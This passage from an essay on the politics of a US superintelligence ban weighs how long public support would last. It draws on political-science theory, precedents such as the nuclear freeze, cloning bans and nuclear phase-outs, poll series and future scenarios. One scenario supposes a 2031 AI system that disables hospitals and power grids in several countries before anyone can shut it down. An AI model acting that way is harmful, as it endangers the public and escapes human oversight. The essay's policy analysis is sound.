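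Suppose, on an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 10, the public wants AI rules at 7 and the law stands at 2, so demand for stricter rules is 5. If Congress then passes a ban that people regard as a 9, demand falls to −2. Most people would then answer no if a poll asked whether the government should do more about AI, even though they still want rules at 7.

Some of the poll support that helped pass a ban would therefore probably fade after it became law. That would not by itself mean voters regretted the ban. It would be a warning only if the law went further than they wanted. The Sanders-Casar package might, since two-thirds of voters in June 2026 preferred safety standards to a halt at the current level of AI. A ban on superintelligence alone is less likely to go too far.

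James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, focused more on who keeps fighting over a policy after the public stops paying attention. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few organized groups or are spread across everyone. Policies that impose costs on a few groups to benefit everyone are the hardest to pass, because those groups have a strong reason to organize and the people who benefit have little. Such policies usually need a skilled advocate who can exploit a scandal or a crisis. The standard example is Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars, which led to a federal law in 1966.

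A superintelligence ban fits this description closely. Everyone, including people not yet born, would benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe, while a few companies and their investors would bear most of the immediate cost. Those companies and investors have more than $3 trillion in spending commitments to protect. Much of the money behind the groups that outspent the industry in the 2026 elections came from Anthropic, whose chief executive opposes even a pause, so that money might not be available to defend a ban.

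### Whose preferences become law

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page supported this pessimism with data in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). For 1,779 survey questions about proposed federal policy changes between 1981 and 2002, they checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people at the middle of the income distribution, people at the 90th percentile, and major interest groups. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no effect on the outcome. Even when 80 percent of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

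Critics think the paper understates ordinary people's influence. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that the statistical model explained less than a tenth of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found majorities of the middle class and the affluent disagreed on only 185. On those, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that when two groups mostly want the same things, average citizens will mostly get what they want, even if politicians are listening to the rich.

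Whether affluent people disagree with everyone else therefore matters for a superintelligence ban. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent of people in households earning more than $200,000 were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 35 percent of all adults. But 76 percent of this higher-income group were also concerned about it, compared with 80 percent of all adults. Affluent people seem to see more to gain from AI without being much less worried about it. Nobody has reported how they would vote on a ban.

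The critics' case is strong on the influence of the rich, but it doesn't refute the paper's finding that change of any kind is hard to get. That difficulty would hinder a ban's supporters until the ban passed, then help them keep it in place.

### What protects a law once it has passed

Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, so 41 senators could block a bill to repeal a ban, and a president who supported the ban could veto a repeal that passed. The same hurdles that make a ban unlikely in the near term could therefore keep it in place through years when only a minority cared about it. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, at the height of the enthusiasm Downs was writing about, and the law remained in force for decades after that enthusiasm faded.

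Laws can also create groups with a stake in defending them. A federal AI department would employ inspectors and license examiners, and contractors would sell it monitoring equipment. Downs saw the same possibility in the pollution-control industry, which would have an interest in continued spending. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with others that did not. Airline deregulation survived partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks but left Congress free to restore them, which it did. A ban would probably be more secure if companies had built profitable businesses on AI below the cap than if they had kept their largest data centers and research teams ready for the ban to end.

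Opponents can also weaken a law without repealing it, which is easier. Congress can cut the enforcing agency's budget, and a president who dislikes the law can appoint people who barely enforce it.

An international treaty would have defenders in other governments, but it might be easier for the United States to abandon than a statute. President George W. Bush withdrew the country from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and President Trump withdrew it from the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019, both without needing a vote in Congress. If a ban were also written into domestic law, it would still bind American companies after a president left the treaty.

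### Earlier prohibitions

No past ban has put both as much money and as much military advantage at stake as a superintelligence ban would, but several resemble it in some ways.

| Case | Public opinion | Main opponents | Legal form | Duration | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear freeze campaign | About 70% in favor in 1982 | Reagan administration | Nonbinding resolutions and local votes | 1980 to mid-1980s | Reagan refused, and arms talks took its place |
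| Bans on human reproductive cloning | 80–90% of Americans call human cloning morally wrong | Almost nobody | National laws and a European treaty, but no US federal statute | Since the late 1990s | Moral disgust, medical danger and little money at stake preserved them |
| European restrictions on genetically modified crops | Opponents outnumbered supporters about 3 to 1 in 2010 | Seed companies, US government | Case-by-case approval, with national opt-outs | Since 1998 | National governments and retailers preserved them |
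| Nuclear phase-out in Sweden | Nearly all voters in 1980 chose an option that led to a phase-out | Utilities, heavy industry | Decision by parliament with a 2010 deadline | 1980–2010 | Parliament reversed it by two votes |
| Nuclear phase-out in Germany | Large majorities after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but 59% against the last closures in 2023 | Utilities, conservative politicians | Statute | Since 2002 | A foreign accident rescued it, and the plants then closed |

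The nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, is the closest precedent for a superintelligence ban on the question of military advantage. In 1982 voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states where they were on the ballot. A New York Times/CBS News poll that May found about seven in ten Americans in favor, but most turned against a freeze if it would leave the Soviets somewhat stronger or if either side could cheat without getting caught. Pollsters have not yet asked supporters of a superintelligence ban whether they would still favor it if it left China somewhat stronger or if either country could cheat undetected. The 1982 result suggests that a ban without reliable inspection could lose public support.

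The House passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 to 149 in May 1983, and the Senate set one aside by 58 to 40 that October. Neither vote bound the president. Reagan won a landslide the next year against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, and the movement shrank as arms talks resumed. Those talks led to a 1987 treaty that went further than a freeze by requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy one class of missile. People still dispute how much credit the campaign deserves. A superintelligence ban would be less demanding in one respect, because it would forbid a machine nobody has built yet, while the freeze would have stopped factories already making warheads.

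Reproductive cloning is the most encouraging precedent for advocates of a ban. Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, and within a few years dozens of countries had outlawed cloning a human being. They did so before the technology worked on people, just as a superintelligence ban would come before superintelligence existed. The cloning bans have lasted almost thirty years, and nobody has shown convincingly that a cloned child exists. But hardly anyone wanted one. A cloned baby would bring a company little profit and an army no advantage, and infertile couples have other options, so governments have never had to defend these bans against a well-funded industry.

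More than 80 percent of Americans disapproved of human cloning, yet Congress never banned it. The House voted for a ban in 2001 and again in 2003, but that ban would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research. Many senators wanted to protect this research and preferred a bill that banned only cloning to make babies. Each side blocked the other's version. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence, a conditional ban, and a ban on recursive self-improvement could make the same mistake by blocking one another's proposals.

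European rules on genetically modified crops show that a restriction can survive after the public's fears subside. The European Union approved no new modified crop between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delays at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still grow only one modified crop, a type of maize. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation without disputing the science, and most have done so in all or part of their territory. By 2019, only about a quarter of people in a European survey picked genetically modified ingredients from a list as one of their main food-safety worries.

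Europeans could bear the economic cost fairly easily because the rules let farmers import genetically modified soy for their animals. An American ban that let people buy the services of a superintelligence in another country would be just as easy to bear, but it would not make anyone safer. The European rules have also started to become outdated as technology changes. In December 2025, negotiators for the EU's member states and parliament provisionally agreed to relax them for many gene-edited plants, which the original laws did not anticipate. A ban that defines superintelligence by the amount of computation used in training could become outdated in the same way.

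Nuclear power is the closest precedent to superintelligent AI in how much money had already been spent. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. All three options on the ballot envisaged an eventual end to nuclear power, and parliament set a deadline of 2010. Sweden first finished the reactors it was building, which brought its total to twelve. By the deadline it had closed only two, and in June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to allow replacements. The commitment had lasted thirty years, mostly because the difficult part, closing the reactors, was left for later.

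Germany's phase-out nearly ended the same way. A 2002 law banned new plants and limited the life of existing ones. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended their operation by an average of twelve years. Less than five months later, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and Merkel changed course. The Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. When Russia cut off most of its gas supplies to Germany in 2022, the government postponed the final closures by only three and a half months, even though 59 percent of Germans thought the closures were a mistake. Utilities had by then planned for the exit and no longer wanted to reverse it, as Patashnik's account would predict.

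Neither country gave up a military advantage by closing power stations, and both could buy electricity from their neighbors. A government that renounced superintelligence might have no substitute for it if a rival built it.

### What repeated polls show

No pollster has asked the same question about a superintelligence ban in two different years, so the evidence on whether support lasts comes from broader questions about AI.

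| Question | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Quinnipiac | 44% (Apr. 2025), 55% (Mar. 2026), 53% (Sept. 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good, with "equal" as an option | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | 37% (2021), 38%, 52%, 51%, 50%, 52% (2026) |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov | 65% (May–June 2026), 63% (July 2026) |
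| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% (2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (Mar. 2025) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg | 65% (Feb.–Mar. 2026), 68% (June–July 2026) |

The share of people in Quinnipiac's polling who expect AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points up to March 2026, which is too much to be chance. Over the same period, the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points and the share with no opinion fell by 7, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds. In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 53 percent expecting more harm, 2 points lower than in March. If the two samples were about the same size, a gap of nearly 5 points could be chance, so this dip is not evidence that opinion changed.

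It is still surprising that the figure didn't rise. Perhaps the people open to persuasion had already turned against AI. The question may also have been the wrong way to measure alarm, because someone can fear a rogue superintelligence in 2035 and still find a chatbot helpful day to day.

YouGov's polls on the speed of AI are weak evidence that concern is fading, because the May and July polls probably offered different answers. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast, but respondents could choose only too fast, the right pace or too slow. At the end of that month, YouGov (2026) used a different wording that also let people say they didn't know, and 65 percent said too fast. In July, YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. The July answers leave 11 percent of respondents unaccounted for, almost the same as the 12 percent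 who didn't know in the late May poll, so July probably used that version of the question too.

The polls are easier to compare if we leave out people without an opinion. Among the rest, 71 percent said "too fast" in early May, 74 percent around the start of June and 71 percent in July. A change in the question caused almost all of the apparent 8-point fall.

Other pollsters also found little change over the year. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) cites a January Fox News poll in which 59 percent said AI was moving too quickly, close to the 63 percent that Pew Research Center found in February and the 64 percent in September's Associated Press and NORC poll.

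A longer series from Pew Research Center (2026) doesn't fit the issue-attention cycle well. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 to 52 percent between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed within 2 points of that since. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a less steady trend. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell by 9 points after 2023, then rose almost to its earlier level. Both pollsters recruit their panels at random, so the difference may come from the wording of their questions. Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge its effects.

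Fear of extinction has been less stable than general unease. The share of respondents who feared it fell from 46 percent in YouGov's 2023 poll to 36 percent in the late-2024 poll that MarketingProfs describes. Downs would have predicted roughly this decline, since a burst of warnings from scientists was followed by two years in which people mostly used AI for routine tasks such as writing emails. YouGov (2025) reported that the share rose again after March 2025.

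The recovery differed by ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. A ban that began with support from both parties could come to depend on one of them, even as the national average rose.

Few people accept the strongest argument for a ban. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 22 percent agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 percent disagreed. Most people who support a ban must therefore have milder fears or other reasons, such as concern about jobs or distrust of the companies. Those concerns have been steadier than the fear of extinction, but a government could address them with a tax, a labor law or an antitrust case without banning superintelligence.

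The best evidence on whether individuals are changing their minds comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice in 2026, about four months apart. When people were asked whether AI will be good or bad for the country, the correlation between their two answers was 0.64, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect consistency. That is fairly high, but the calculation appears to leave out people who were unsure, who probably have the least settled views. The correlation for how often people said they used AI, a factual question, was similar, at 0.66. Some of the inconsistency must come from real changes and careless answers, so opinions about AI are probably firmer than the 0.64 figure suggests.

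Opinion can also move quickly when an issue becomes concrete. Among the same people, opposition to new data centers nearby rose by about 12 points over the four months, while the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI showed no statistically significant change. Data centers were in the news and on the ballot that summer.

Age may matter more than any of these trends for a law meant to last decades. Gallup found that 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27 percent in 2024. Pew also found that concern kept rising in that age group after it had leveled off among older people. Young adults also care less than older adults about America leading the world in AI. If they keep these views, the electorate of the 2040s could be more supportive of a ban than today's. But that is a big assumption, because in Gallup's 2024 polling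 the same age group was the least worried, or close to it.

### Ten quiet years

Suppose Congress bans superintelligence in 2027, weaker AI stays legal, and China accepts a matching treaty. For ten years nothing terrible happens.

Salience and strength of feeling are the parts of depth most likely to weaken first, and salience was already low in 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 voters in which a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not rank it among their top two issues. That group seems unlikely to become more active once a law appears to have dealt with the danger. A successful ban would also make the danger look like a false alarm, much as parents who have never seen measles can wonder why children need the vaccine.

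Public knowledge of the reasons for the ban would also decline. About 40 million Americans, roughly 15 percent of the adult population, will turn 18 between 2027 and 2037. They would have grown up with the ban and have no adult memory of the arguments for it.

Meanwhile, the downsides of a ban would become easier to see. A delayed cure is an abstraction in 2027, but by 2035 a respected laboratory might announce that a system slightly above the cap could probably design a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Patients and their families would then have a reason to organize, and voters would find them far more sympathetic than a chip company. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists campaigned for faster access to experimental drugs and helped change how the US government approves medicines. Medical research is also the one area where most Americans already expect AI to do good.

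Enforcing a ban would also create new opponents. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues estimate, a project that would have needed 100,000 chips in 2027 would need two in 2037. The rate may well slow before then, but even a much smaller improvement would mean inspecting universities and small firms as well as a few giant data centers. In Wilson's terms, the costs of the ban would no longer fall only on a few organized companies, and ordinary people might start to resent it.

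If 68 percent of people supported a ban at first and 25 percent opposed it, and 2 percentage points moved from support to opposition each year, the split would be 48 to 45 percent after ten years. The ban could survive that decline because 41 senators could block its repeal, but it might not survive a president who stopped enforcing it, since few voters would notice.

A conditional ban would probably do better than a permanent one in these years. Its defenders could tell a patient with Alzheimer's that the ban will end once scientists know how to control superintelligence, and point to the progress so far. Defenders of a permanent ban would have to say that no discovery could ever justify lifting it. Public indifference would also favor a ban with the two conditions in the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, because lifting it would require strong public support and keeping it would not.

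Unlike a permanent ban, a conditional ban would give companies conditions to fight over. They would fund research that found systems safe and lobby for sympathetic people to judge whether scientists agree. Congress could reduce this problem by naming the body that decides whether the conditions are met, giving its members long terms and barring them from owning shares in AI companies.

### An accident or a rival's breakthrough

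Suppose that in 2031 an AI system, legal under the ban, disables hospitals and power grids in several countries before anyone can shut it down. Support for the ban would become stronger and more salient almost immediately, as opposition to nuclear power did after Fukushima. Politicians planning to weaken the law would drop the idea. But many people would mistakenly blame superintelligence for something a weaker system had done, and might demand a much lower cap, which would turn users of everyday AI against the policy. Some of the new support would also be unstable, fading once the hospitals reopened.

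Both permanent and conditional bans would survive such an accident. A conditional ban would become harder to lift, because few scientists would agree soon afterward that they could control anything more powerful. Advocates could use the months of high attention to obtain the longest-lasting measures, such as an inspection agency with secure funding or a treaty that other governments would defend.

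A rival's breakthrough would threaten the ban far more. If American intelligence agencies reported in 2031 that China had secretly built a superintelligence, or was a year away, the ban's biggest downside, falling behind a rival, would no longer be hypothetical. Voters would have to decide whether they still accepted it, and the polls on the nuclear freeze suggest that many would not. A president could probably persuade Congress to lift the ban within weeks, even if the law called it permanent.

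German voters faced a milder version of this choice in 2022, when the loss of Russian gas made nuclear power look much more valuable. Most wanted to keep the last reactors, but the phase-out went ahead, mainly because the industry had already prepared to close them. An American ban would be protected in the same way only if companies had dismantled the means to build superintelligence, and a government worried about China would be reluctant to let them.

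Neither kind of ban, as currently proposed, deals well with a rival that cheats. The conditions in the 2025 statement concern safety and public support, so a Chinese breakthrough would not satisfy them, and an American government that wanted to respond quickly would have to break or repeal the law. Treaties often include exit clauses for such cases. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. A conditional ban could include a similar clause, which might suspend the prohibition only after inspectors or a court confirmed a violation. That would give both governments some time to negotiate before they started to race, and give voters a reason to believe that supporting the ban did not mean accepting defeat.
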